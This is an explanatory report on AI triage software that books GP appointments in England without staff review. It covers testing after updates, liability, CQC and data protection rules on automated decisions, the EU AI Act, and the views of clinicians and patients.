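Evidence that the software is safe applies only to the version and settings that were tested, and to the services it was booking patients into at the time. The back pain update removed questions, and six months of clean audits before it would not have shown whether that was safe.

| Change | What earlier checks no longer cover | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
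| New model version | Accuracy and the threshold for an urgent rating | Rerun old requests, have clinicians read every changed rating, then run the new version in the background on live requests |
| New clinical logic | Whether patients still get the questions that reveal an emergency | Have lay testers act out urgent cases on the changed pathway and on related ones |
| Remapped appointment type | Whether a correct rating leads to an early enough slot | Send a test patient through at each level of urgency, with free slots and with a full diary |
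| New local service | Whether the service can treat the patient and will accept the case | Confirm its opening hours and exclusions, then follow the first 20 patients until someone has seen them |

When a practice reruns old requests through a new version of the software, clinicians can read only those whose ratings change. If the new version rates 80 of 2,000 requests differently, reading those takes under three hours, whereas reading all 2,000 would take about 67. Clinicians should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 patients were truly urgent and each version misses two. The totals match, but if the versions miss different patients, the new one has corrected two errors and introduced two others, which the practice's exclusion rules may not cover.

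Rerunning old requests through the new version fails when an update adds questions, because the old requests contain no answers to them. It can also mislead when an update removes a question, if the software rates old answers that it would no longer collect. The update in the woman's case could have passed such a test if the new version had read the old answers about numbness. Testers would have found the gap by starting from a description of the illness and filling in the live questionnaire.

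Local changes can do as much damage as new software. A practice might rename its "GP urgent" appointments "GP same day" and forget that the software still searches for the old name. The software then finds no urgent slots and applies the fallback rule to every urgent patient. Heath (2025), in *Richard Moss*, describes a simpler problem at a surgery in Yorkshire, where staff got an alert to send a referral only if the doctor had manually selected that option. A doctor meant to refer a man with chest discomfort to a chest pain clinic, but nobody sent the referral, and the man died ten weeks later. The coroner could not determine that a referral would have saved him, but a setting like this should appear in a hazard log.

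NHS Resolution advises organisations to document how they monitor a model for drift (a gradual change in performance) and who may alter the thresholds. For automatic booking, they should also document who can edit the appointment types. The practice should negotiate notice of updates, a description of each change, and the right to return affected requests to staff until it has finished its checks. Correcting a spelling mistake needs no clinical testing, but if a supplier describes every release as "routine", the practice cannot tell which releases need it.

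### Who answers for the harm

If the woman seeks compensation, she will probably claim against the practice. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation far more likely than claims against the developer of an AI product. The state pays for successful claims against GP practices in England under a scheme that covers all their staff automatically. NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for General Practice frequently asked questions* confirms that the scheme covers triage of patients' requests, "including for appointments requested or booked online".

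That answer does not mention bookings made without staff. The scheme covers an act or omission by the practice, or by anyone it employs or engages, in connection with diagnosis, care or treatment. Software is not an employee, so a claim would presumably rest on how the practice decided to use the software, configured it or supervised the results. Cover seems likely on that basis, but a practice would do well to get NHS Resolution's answer in writing before it starts using the software. The scheme does not normally help with complaints, professional regulation or inquests unless the patient also claims compensation, so GPs still need a medical defence body.

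Using a supplier doesn't relieve the practice of its own duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, addressed this in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement written by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, explains that an NHS trust using AI keeps a duty to patients that it cannot delegate, and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. Clyde & Co was writing about hospitals, but the article in Pulse extends the point to primary care providers when responsibility can't clearly be attributed to anyone else.

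The individual clinician's position is less familiar. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that doctors may become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for a defective system because they followed its advice. Its example is a GP who accepts a wrong dose recommendation. In the back pain case, no GP saw the request, so none accepted a recommendation. A duty doctor who ignored the out-of-hours report would be responsible for that failure, and the partners would have to justify switching off the review.

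The clinical safety officer can't promise that the supplier's questions are right. But she could reasonably face criticism for approving a safety case that relied on a check nobody made, or for letting automatic booking continue after a major update without new evidence. An officer who works for several practices should ask who indemnifies her for that approval, since she may not treat patients at any of them.

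The supplier is responsible for its questions, its model and the accuracy of what it told the practice. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That should concern sellers of automatic booking more than sellers of software that only flags urgent requests. A practice that has paid compensation, or NHS Resolution on its behalf, may be able to recover money from the supplier under the contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. NHS Resolution therefore advises requiring the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover, and warns that organisations which agree to carry the risk themselves may take on additional liability.

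### What the courts have not decided

NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment that uses AI. The existing test, from the Bolam case, is whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the defendant did. A later case, Bolitho, added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. A practice could find GPs who support automatic booking, but they would have to defend it without published figures on how often the software under-triages when nobody checks.

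The woman's lawyers could also quote NHS Resolution's advice that clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. The practice might reply that the advice describes AI as a support for clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", and that it had authorised the software to book. NHS Resolution doesn't specify who can give that authorisation. However, Clyde & Co reports that, in the Taskforce's view, a professional could also be negligent for failing to use an effective AI system. A practice that leaves urgent requests unread for three days might one day face that argument.

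A court would also have to decide whether to judge the booking against what a competent receptionist would have done or what a GP reading the form would have done. The nearest precedent may be *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2018 that a hospital had breached its duty when a receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about the wait. That decision makes it hard to dismiss a booking as mere administration, but it concerned information given by a human receptionist, not a booking made by software.

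Even if the practice was careless, the woman must prove that the carelessness probably caused her injury. Suppose experts agree that a same-day referral on Monday would have saved bladder function in 60 of 100 similar patients. She has then shown that the delay probably caused the damage, and can recover full compensation for it. If the figure is 40, she will normally recover nothing for it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply a looser test to AI, requiring only that the error materially contributed to the damage. She would also need to show what the software should have done, which may be impossible if nobody kept the version used on Monday.

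A patient could lose a claim against the practice even if the software was plainly wrong. If the practice chose the software carefully, tested it and monitored it properly, it may not have been negligent, and the patient would have to pursue the developer instead. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injury from a defective product without proving fault, but Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports the Taskforce's view that the Act is confined to tangible products and is unlikely to cover most professional AI tools. Medical Protection expects a new EU directive that treats software as a product to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, so patients there could have a claim that is not available in England.

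The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes including software and AI in the definition of a product. Courts could presume a defect where proving one is exceptionally difficult, although the producer could try to rebut the presumption. The Commission also wants to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. For automatic booking, liability could depend on whether a practice that remaps its appointments has substantially modified the product or only used it. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate before any proposal took effect.

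## What inspectors and data protection law require

A court considers automatic booking only after an injured patient has sued, but two regulators can step in earlier. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects general practices in England, can ask how a practice supervises its software. The Information Commission enforces data protection law, which restricts the important decisions that software may make about people on its own. An audit may satisfy CQC without helping the practice meet the Information Commission's requirements.

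### What CQC asks of practices

In its AI guidance, CQC tells GP practices to demonstrate that AI is a "support tool – not a replacement for human oversight". Inspectors look for proof in audits, incident logs and other quality improvement work. They also expect a hazard log, a clinical safety officer and trained staff. If a tool comes from an NHS procurement list, the practice may assume the developer has met the relevant standards, but must still show that it uses the tool for its intended purpose.

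Automatic booking can meet the "support tool" wording only if overseeing the system as a whole is enough. On a strict reading, a support tool helps a person do a job. A receptionist or GP used to decide how long the woman with heartburn could wait, and now neither does, so the software isn't supporting anyone. On this reading, only review before booking would comply fully, and review by exception would comply only for the requests that reach staff.

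On a looser reading, monitoring and audit are enough. CQC wrote "human oversight", not "human decisions", and in the same passage asks for monitoring and evaluation of outputs and processes. The evidence it names also favours this reading, because audits and incident logs record what has already happened. If CQC wanted someone to approve every booking, it would more naturally ask for a record of approvals. Its list of common products includes automated triage systems that question patients and direct them to a care pathway, and it doesn't mention staff between those steps. CQC also advises there against using chatbots to support diagnosis, but gives no such warning about triage.

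The looser reading fits the GP guidance better, but the principles that CQC published for all health and social care in May 2026 support the stricter one. According to CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026), AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making". Continuous monitoring comes under a separate principle, human oversight. If monitoring alone satisfied both principles, the one about decisions would be redundant.

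Automatic booking replaces a person's decision about whether a particular patient can safely wait a week. A practice could argue that people still make the decisions, since clinicians wrote the questions, the partners chose the settings and a GP will decide on treatment at the appointment, but that is true only of the treatment.

Neither document is law, so to act against a practice, CQC would have to rely on the regulations it enforces, such as Regulation 12 on safe care and Regulation 17 on good governance. CQC's summary of these regulations mentions safe equipment, effective risk management and monitoring of outputs, but not a person's approval of each decision. A practice with thorough audits would therefore have a reasonable case that it complies, though a practice with a dashboard that nobody has to read would struggle to make that case under either reading.

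A supplier would gain little by calling its software "rule-based". CQC distinguishes AI, which learns from data, from rules-based automation, which gives the same result every time, but its guidance applies to all digital solutions in a practice. Although the "support tool" sentence mentions only AI, an inspector is unlikely to accept weaker supervision of software that does the same job.

### What inspections have shown

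Neither CQC document cites an inspection report that discusses automated triage, so practices have no worked example to follow. Pulse's *Use of AI ‘does not predict specific rating’ during inspections, says CQC* describes CQC's pilot of a new framework for inspecting primary care, which starts with 40 inspections and continues over the summer and autumn. The draft framework gave AI in clinical care pathways as an example of the innovation expected of an "outstanding" practice, but CQC then clarified that whether a practice uses AI does not predict its rating.

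An inspector could choose a recent booking and ask who read it and when. It may be acceptable that nobody read it before the appointment if the practice can also produce recent audit results, the clinical safety officer's reasons for allowing that type of request, and an example of a booking rule it suspended after an error. A supplier's certificate does not provide this evidence. CQC does not assess or approve specific technologies, so it would have to judge how the practice had used the product.

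### The new rules on automated decisions

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced new rules on automated decisions into the UK GDPR, the main law on personal data. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought them into force on 5 February 2026. They apply when software makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on that person.

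The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), then the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was still a draft in June. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, would probably not appear before 2027. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September with the same role and powers, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Practices should check for a final version before relying on details of the draft.

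### Whether a GP appointment is a significant decision

A supplier of fixed-rule software might first deny that the software decides anything. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), says that a system that only applies a rule that a person has set is not making its own decision. Its example is a business that has chosen in advance which payment cards to accept.

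Triage differs from this because the software evaluates the patient. Evaluating someone's health by automated means is a form of profiling under the UK GDPR, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) explains that a system can be covered without using AI. Its closest example is a hospital system that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories using their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. The ICO counts this as automated decision-making if the hospital triages patients on that basis without meaningful human involvement.

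It is easier to argue that the booking layer is applying a preset rule when it matches a routine rating to a free slot. But the patient experiences the rating and the slot as a single decision about when someone will see her. The ICO warns that organisations can miss that the rules apply if they misidentify the decision.

Whether the effect is significant is less certain. An appointment on Tuesday instead of Monday makes little difference to someone who needs a contraceptive pill check. The patient usually chooses from several slots, and can phone if none is suitable. But the ICO's factors for judging this include access to essential public services and effects on health, such as access to medical interventions. Sending a patient to a pharmacy when she asked for a GP comes closer to a refusal, and the ICO gives refusing access to a public service as an example of a legal effect.

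The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they are confident they can identify the people it significantly affects. The practice can't do this for routine bookings, because the people worst affected are those whose urgent problem the software missed. If the practice could identify them, it would have given them an earlier appointment. It should therefore treat automatic booking of clinical requests as significant unless the law says otherwise. Ministers could settle this by making regulations under the Act, with Parliament's approval, that specify which decisions count as significant.

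### What counts as human involvement

Under the ICO's draft, the person involved must assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. They must do this for every decision, not just in spot checks, because decisions nobody checks have no human involvement.

An audit the next day does not count as meaningful human involvement, even if the auditor can bring an appointment forward, because the software has already applied the decision to the patient. Having doctors design the questions doesn't count either. Neither does having a receptionist type in a caller's answers, since the ICO considers a decision automated even when a person enters the data.

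Choosing her own slot gives the patient less involvement than it seems to. She can choose Wednesday over Thursday, but she can't change the rating that limited her to those days, and she has no training in how the system works.

GP Triage's dashboard lets staff open and overrule any request, but the Act suggests that this opportunity alone is not enough. For the intelligence services, the Act defines an entirely automated decision as one where the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An override button would meet that test even if nobody used it. Parliament set a different test for everyone else, including GP practices, based on whether there was meaningful human involvement.

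The table applies both readings of CQC's wording, and the ICO's draft, to different ways of supervising bookings.

| Arrangement | CQC, strict reading | CQC, looser reading | Meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review before booking | Meets it | Meets it if the practice also audits | Yes |
| Staff approve proposals without reading them | Fails | Fails unless audits correct the problem | No |
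| Review by exception, with audit | Only for requests staff read | Probably meets it | Only for requests staff read before booking |
| Audit after booking | Fails | Probably meets it | No |
| Dashboard with nobody assigned to it | Fails | Fails | No |

Hurried review could be the worst choice legally. A practice that gives a clinician two minutes per request may believe she is meaningfully involved and so never set up the safeguards that automated decisions require. If automation bias leads her to approve whatever the software proposes, the practice has neither meaningful human involvement nor safeguards. The ICO recommends recording how the person took part. A useful record would include the time spent on each request and the share of proposals changed.

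### The limit on health data

Lack of human involvement doesn't make a decision unlawful. For most personal data, the 2025 Act now allows automated decisions as long as the safeguards are in place. Health data is different, and automatic booking can hardly avoid using it. A significant decision based even partly on health data may be fully automated only under one of these conditions:

- The patient has given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based.
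- The decision is necessary for a contract with the patient, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The reform changed little for a GP practice. The ICO's guidance on the previous law, *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, also required explicit consent or substantial public interest for health data.

A practice could ask for consent with a tick box on the form, but that consent must be specific, informed and freely given. The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) advises public authorities to avoid relying on consent, since people may feel that they have no choice. GP practices count as public authorities for their NHS work. A patient who has to wait 45 minutes on the phone after refusing has little choice. The case for relying on consent would be stronger if refusing meant only that a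 member of staff read the same form that morning. If the software also uses the medical record, the consent has to cover that too.

The contract condition suits private medicine better than NHS care. The ICO gives the example of a company offering remote consultations, whose automated triage may be necessary for its contract with the patient. NHS patients have no such contract with their practice, because the practice's contract is with the NHS.

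A practice needs legal authority for automated decisions, but according to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), no statute has to mention them. The practice could rely on its existing powers if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve its purpose, and it must document why. It also needs to meet one of the 23 substantial public interest conditions in data protection law. NHS organisations usually justify using health data under a different provision, which covers providing health care, so a practice's standard privacy notice may not mention the condition it needs for automated decisions.

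Proportionality is hard to show. The ICO does not accept efficiency or consistency alone as sufficient, and an organisation can't call automation necessary if a less intrusive method would reasonably do the job. One obvious alternative is software that flags urgent requests and leaves the booking to staff. The practice might respond that full review takes too much staff time and makes urgent patients wait. That argument is serious, but no trial has tested whether patients are at least as safe when nobody reads their requests first, which weakens the practice's case legally as well as clinically.

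Rapid Health's data protection pack for practices (2025) describes the practice as the data controller, which decides how and why to use the data, and Rapid Health as the processor, which acts on the practice's behalf. The pack helps practices write a data protection impact assessment but isn't one, so each practice must still write its own. The law requires this assessment before a practice starts using AI, according to the NHS's *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals*. The practice should use it to record which health data condition it relies on and why it rejected clinician review before booking.

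### What patients are entitled to know and do

When software alone makes a significant decision, the patient has a right to receive information about it, give her view, contest the result and have a person intervene. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must explain the particular decision, including what influenced it, not just provide a general privacy notice. When it does so, it should also tell the patient how to challenge the decision.

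For the woman with heartburn, the confirmation might read: "Software chose this appointment using your answers. It rated your problem as routine because you did not report trouble swallowing, weight loss or pain when you exert yourself. Nobody at the practice has read your request yet. If any of this is wrong, or you think you should be seen sooner, reply or ring us and a clinician will look at your request today."

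An explanation like this could also catch errors, because the mention of exertion might make her realise the stairs matter. But it could equally teach patients which answers lead to an earlier slot. The practice can reduce that risk by describing the factors without revealing the threshold.

The ICO gives organisations up to one month to act on a challenge, or three if it is complex, which is too long for a patient whose appointment is days away. Organisations must also act without undue delay, which for a possible medical emergency should mean minutes or hours. A trained person with the authority to move the appointment has to look at the patient's original answers and anything the patient adds. Running the answers through the software again would not count. A random audit that happened to include the booking would not count either, because this right depends on the patient asking.

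Staff should be able to manage the reviews. If the software books 273 of 300 requests a day and one in a hundred of those patients asks for a review, staff have about three to do, which takes 18 minutes at six minutes each. If one in ten asks, the reviews take 2 hours 42 minutes, and the practice should ask why so many patients distrust the result. The ICO also recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system.

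CQC's advice on consent may mislead practices. CQC tells them to inform patients about AI and allow them to object, and explains that implied consent is enough for software that writes up consultations. That advice concerns the common law of confidentiality and does not remove the separate limit on automated decisions that use health data.

Existing privacy notices may also need rewriting. Operose Health, a group that runs GP practices, tells patients that its AI technologies "do not replace professional clinical judgement". That is a reasonable promise if staff read the requests, but a practice that copied the wording and then switched on automatic booking would probably be misleading its patients.

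### The duty to offer another route

CQC considers a non-digital route to care essential, and the NHS contract requires practices to keep their phone line and front desk open throughout core hours. The Equality Act 2010 also requires them to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a patient's learning disability makes the questionnaire unreliable, a reasonable adjustment might be to replace it with a conversation with someone who knows her.

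None of this guarantees that a person will make the decision. A practice can answer the phone promptly, type every caller's symptoms into the software and read out the appointment it selects. The patient has used a non-digital route, but the decision is just as automated as one made online. If the practice relies on explicit consent, it must get it over the phone too. It would be simpler to let reception staff pass callers who want a human decision straight to the duty clinician. Patients who refuse consent online would then also have a real alternative.

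### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act shows how another legal system handles the same problem. It does not govern practices in England, but suppliers that sell in the EU will have to follow it. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, triage software can be classed as high-risk in two main ways.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This plainly covers an emergency department's triage software. It probably doesn't cover a GP system that mostly handles sore knees and rashes, but such a system will sometimes have to recognise a heart attack, so the answer may depend on its intended purpose. The annex also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. Sending someone to a pharmacy instead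 of a GP might count, but eligibility normally means whether a person is entitled to a service, not how soon they need it.

The other route to high-risk status is medical device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess that device before sale. Devices in Class IIa and above need this assessment, but ordinary Class I software does not. A manufacturer that places its product in Class I, the lowest class, therefore also avoids the high-risk duties that the AI Act would impose through this route.

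| System | Likely position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Learned model that triages patients in an emergency department | High-risk, because Annex III lists it |
| Learned triage model for general practice, Class IIa or above | High-risk through device law |
| Learned triage model for general practice, Class I | Probably not high-risk, unless Annex III covers it |
| Triage that only follows rules written by people | Probably not AI under the Act, though device law may apply |
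| Software that only finds a free slot | Probably not high-risk |

Systems that follow only human-written rules may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI requires a capacity to infer and its introductory text excludes software that only carries out such rules. A fixed-rule symptom checker used across a country could therefore face lighter duties than a learned model used in a few clinics, even if both send patients to the wrong place equally often. CQC covers both kinds of software in one set of guidance, which makes more sense for patients.

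Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. But for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's legislators therefore considered requiring checks on individual results but did not require them for triage.

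This makes Article 14 closer to the looser reading of CQC's guidance, but an organisation using a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a dashboard that nobody watches would not be enough. It is also hard to see how staff could override a booking they had no reason to open, so a regulator might expect the system to at least flag the riskier requests for them to review.

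Patients' rights would depend on why a system is classed as high-risk. If its use is listed in Annex III, patients must be told that it is helping to make decisions about them, and they have a right to an explanation. A patient whose GP uses a triage model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device would have to rely on EU data protection law instead.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028.

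## How clinicians and patients have judged unreviewed triage

CQC and data protection law allow general practices some use of automatic booking. Doctors' and nurses' organisations would restrict it more, although none appears to have published a position on automatic booking itself. Their statements concern AI in general, or the triage tool in the NHS App, whose advice clinicians review during the trial. Researchers have also mostly asked people about triage that a professional checks or completes.

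### What the professional bodies want

The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), the professional body and trade union for nursing staff, has taken the strictest position. In the *Royal College of Nursing Response to the MHRA Call for Evidence*, it told the National Commission that AI "must not operate autonomously" and that registered professionals must stay responsible for decisions. It also opposed automation that would "replace, downgrade, or diminish" the professional input of staff. Automatic booking would do that at a practice where a GP now reads every request, but less so where a receptionist with no clinical training gives out appointments.

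The RCN's latest statement is looser. In *Patient safety must be at heart of NHS technology upgrade* (2026), its response to the NHS App announcement in July, chief nursing officer Lynn Woolsey asked for a guarantee that a health professional would make decisions "at key points in that process". UKNIP reported this as a call for professionals to keep the final decision, which is more than she said. Automatic booking would meet her request if the appointment itself is the key point. Given the earlier submission, she more likely meant that a professional should decide before the NHS sends a patient anywhere, but the RCN has not said which points are key.

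The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2026) wrote in its evidence to the Commission that AI systems must be "decision-supporters, not decision-makers". It asked for "audit trails showing clinician review", which a practice can't produce for a booking that no clinician has reviewed. However, the RCGP was answering a question about who is liable when a doctor follows or overrides an AI's advice, and may not have been thinking of software that acts before any doctor is involved. On its policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it lists triage among the common uses of AI in primary care but does not say who must make the final decision.

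The two colleges disagree about how much the law should change. The RCGP wants a complete overhaul and would treat AI tools in general practice as Class II devices or higher by default, which would stop suppliers of AI triage from declaring their own products to be Class I. It also considers the two NHS safety standards unfit for AI in general practice, because they make every practice repeat much the same risk assessment. The RCN thinks the framework needs only minor adjustments, since its main worry is that the NHS will use AI outside the framework.

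The BMA's position on AI is older and less specific. Its *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare*, from October 2024, says patients should be able to opt out of AI or dispute its decisions, and doctors should be able to challenge them. The summary of the principles does not require a clinician to make the final decision. The document also classes appointment scheduling as an administrative use of AI and triage as a clinical one, and automatic booking involves both.

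During a dispute with the government over online access in autumn 2025, the BMA said that online systems could not distinguish urgent requests from non-urgent ones, according to Healthcare Management's *GPs in England give Streeting 48 hours to avoid dispute*. In a letter that November, the BMA asked NHS England to tell practices that online tools are for non-urgent requests only, and that patients who need urgent same-day triage must phone or come in. This demand would rule out much automatic booking in practice.

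That dispute was about online forms rather than AI, and a supplier could reply that its software is designed to recognise urgency. The BMA's rule would still depend on someone or something recognising it. If the software can't, the patient would have to, and the woman who got heartburn when she climbed the stairs thought her problem was routine.

### Conditions for using AI triage

In a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), Alamoudi and colleagues define AI triage as software that recommends how urgent a request is or where it should go, "with or without clinician oversight". Their conditions for it cover both cases, and they do not insist that a clinician make the decision.

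They call triage safety-critical because a wrong rating can delay a diagnosis, leave someone treating a serious illness at home, or send people to hospital needlessly. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. A model built mainly from data on younger, white patients who speak the majority language may give a lower rating to someone who describes the same symptoms differently. Staff who trust the software may then leave that rating uncorrected.

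Alamoudi and colleagues describe a review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used data from real patients in hospitals or emergency departments, and the three on primary care used written cases or interviews. Even an accurate model could be unsafe if it sends too many patients to a practice's urgent slots or if staff misread its output, and existing studies can't rule this out. Alamoudi and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the whole practice works with the software.

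They set three conditions. Researchers should evaluate the software in general practice as patients use it, and count outcomes such as delayed diagnoses and avoidable emergency visits. Researchers should also report results by age, ethnicity, language and deprivation, and by combinations of these. After launch, someone must keep checking for drift and for errors that affect particular groups, and must record incidents in a standard form.

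Ideally, researchers would allocate practices at random. Where they can't, Alamoudi and colleagues would accept a comparison of trends before and after practices adopt the software with trends in similar practices that don't have it. The evaluation of The Groves was much weaker because it compared one practice only with its own past.

A fair study would apply the same conditions to the 8am phone queue, which favours people who are free at that time and can stay on hold for half an hour.

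### What staff have said

The most detailed account from staff comes from Sweden. In *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, Gyberg, Nygren and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who worked for a public online service that handles about 50,000 consultations a year: three nurses, two GPs, two psychologists and three people in digital or quality roles. The interviews took place by video in January 2024 and lasted 50 minutes on average. The service had tried three applications for questioning patients and dropped one over safety concerns.

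Patients of the service answer automated questions and can then book a short video meeting. As with automatic booking, they use software before they deal with any staff. But a professional then uses the meeting to finish the triage and decide whether the patient has come to the right place.

The staff trusted their own assessment of a patient more than the software's. They found some of its questions irrelevant or impossible to answer, such as one asking patients whether they thought they had Alzheimer's disease. Patients could not go back and correct an answer, and staff reading the summary sometimes couldn't tell the patient's words from the software's. They dealt with this by reading old records and asking again in different words. They gave the software some credit because its suggested diagnoses occasionally included one they had overlooked.

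Booking settings also caused problems. After one system change, patients were booked with a doctor unless they asked for someone else. A nurse said doctors' appointments then ran out so quickly that the service had to ask doctors during the day to take extra shifts. Psychologists also saw patients who only needed a prescription. Comparing urgency ratings would not reveal this kind of fault.

Gyberg and colleagues conclude that safety depends on staff continually making such repairs. With automatic booking in England, the repair might not happen until the appointment a week later. The study can't show how often repairs were needed, because the service's manager chose whom to invite and the researchers had no data on patients' outcomes. People who see themselves as the safeguard may also overestimate how much they catch.

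GPs were more favourable in *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, which compared Visiba's ratings with a GP's. The researchers interviewed eight GPs, who were highly confident in the software when it advised self-care or identified an emergency. They were less sure of it in complex cases, partly because it could not use the medical record. The University of Oxford describes this as a general weakness of current systems, which rely almost entirely on the symptoms a patient reports at that moment.

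The GPs' confidence covers only part of what automatic booking does, because most cases fall between the extremes, where the software has to choose between an appointment tomorrow and one next week. Their confidence in self-care advice also calls for some caution, since a GP may never hear about a patient who followed bad advice and ended up in hospital.

Receptionists' jobs would change most. In their editorial *Building stronger primary care with AI*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2026) write that there is little research on how non-clinical staff in primary care use or view AI. They report that these staff often fear losing their jobs to automation, but give no figures. They respond that AI will probably reshape the jobs, with care navigators checking and acting on the software's output. Automatic booking removes much of that checking, so reception staff would be left with exceptions, phone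 calls and perhaps some of the auditing.

### What patients have said

The researchers who interviewed the eight GPs also measured patients' satisfaction, which was lower among people aged 60 and over. Older patients' adjusted odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating were a quarter of younger patients' (odds ratio 0.25, confidence interval 0.12 to 0.52). If 80 in every 100 younger patients were satisfied, for example, that ratio would mean 50 in every 100 older patients were. The confidence interval would put the older group's figure between about 32 and 68, and even 68 is well below 80.

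However, satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. An older patient may dislike typing symptoms into a phone but still get the right rating, and another patient may be pleased with a quick appointment even though the software missed an urgent problem.

For *A Human, Organization, and Technology Perspective on Patients’ Experiences*, Swedish researchers interviewed 25 patients at five primary care centres that had tried automated history-taking by chat. Here too, a professional was at the other end of the chat. Patients found it an easy way to contact staff in writing, but less suitable for acute or complex problems. They also felt that the questions reflected what professionals needed to know.

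In England, the government asked members of the public about triage through the NHS App at a summit on the future of the NHS. According to *Chapter 7* of the government's account of the summit, they accepted the idea, assuming that patients would still have a choice. They worried that a pharmacist might miss a serious illness in someone who was usually healthy. This concern is about where patients are sent, so it would apply equally if a receptionist sent them there.

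When the government announced the App tool, Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a campaign group for older people, warned that people in pain or confusion might misreport their symptoms, UKNIP reports. His concern applies more strongly to automatic booking, because in the App trial a clinician at least sees the answers.

Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* (CRDM means clinical reasoning and decision making) reports that health workers and the public find AI that assists a clinician more acceptable than AI that acts without a person involved in each decision. Digital Health's *People want reform of AI regulation in healthcare but not overhaul* reports that respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence were also more comfortable with AI that supports clinicians. These respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

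### Views on automatic booking itself

One British study of online consultations covered automatic booking. According to Alamoudi and colleagues' summary, researchers spoke to 16 staff and 24 patients from 14 practices in 2020 and 2021, and identified automatic booking as one of seven uses for AI. Participants hoped for less work and faster help, but feared impersonal care and wrong triage. Whether they would accept AI depended on clinical oversight, prompt replies and continuing evaluation. The Groves did not introduce Smart Triage until 2023, so most participants were probably judging automatic booking without having used it.

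People who have tried unreviewed triage judge it more favourably, but suppliers publish most of their accounts. These users say patients queue less, appointments go to those who need them rather than those who ring first, and clinicians no longer spend hours sorting requests. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*, for example, quotes Carmelo Insalaco, chief executive of Rapid Health, which sells Smart Triage.

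Sutton Coldfield Group Practice, where the phones became much quieter on Mondays, is a Rapid Health customer. The Lichfield practice that reportedly saved 30 hours a week and £163,000 a year is a customer of GP Triage, which published the figures. If the whole saving comes from those hours, each hour is worth about £104, which suggests that the company was counting doctors' time. A practice that tried automatic booking and gave it up is unlikely to appear in a supplier's publicity, though customers can be honest and know more than outsiders about how the software works on a busy morning.

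Two other often-quoted supporters were describing the NHS App tool, not automatic booking. Dr Ragu Rajan, who works at the Sussex practice that ran the trial, says the tool lets patients explain their needs and reach the right care first. Health secretary James Murray argues in LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app* that patients who use the App free up staff for those who would rather phone.

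The claim about need is morally the strongest of the three, because a phone queue favors patients who keep calling. It also depends most on accurate ratings. Software that misjudges urgency would replace one unfair queue with another, and patients would find the new unfairness harder to notice.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

| Objection | Best available reply | What the dispute turns on |
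|---|---|---|
| Software will miss urgent problems | Receptionists miss them too, and urgent requests can sit unread in an inbox | Facts |
| People in pain or confusion will give wrong answers | They also do so on the phone, and software can ask again in other words | Facts |
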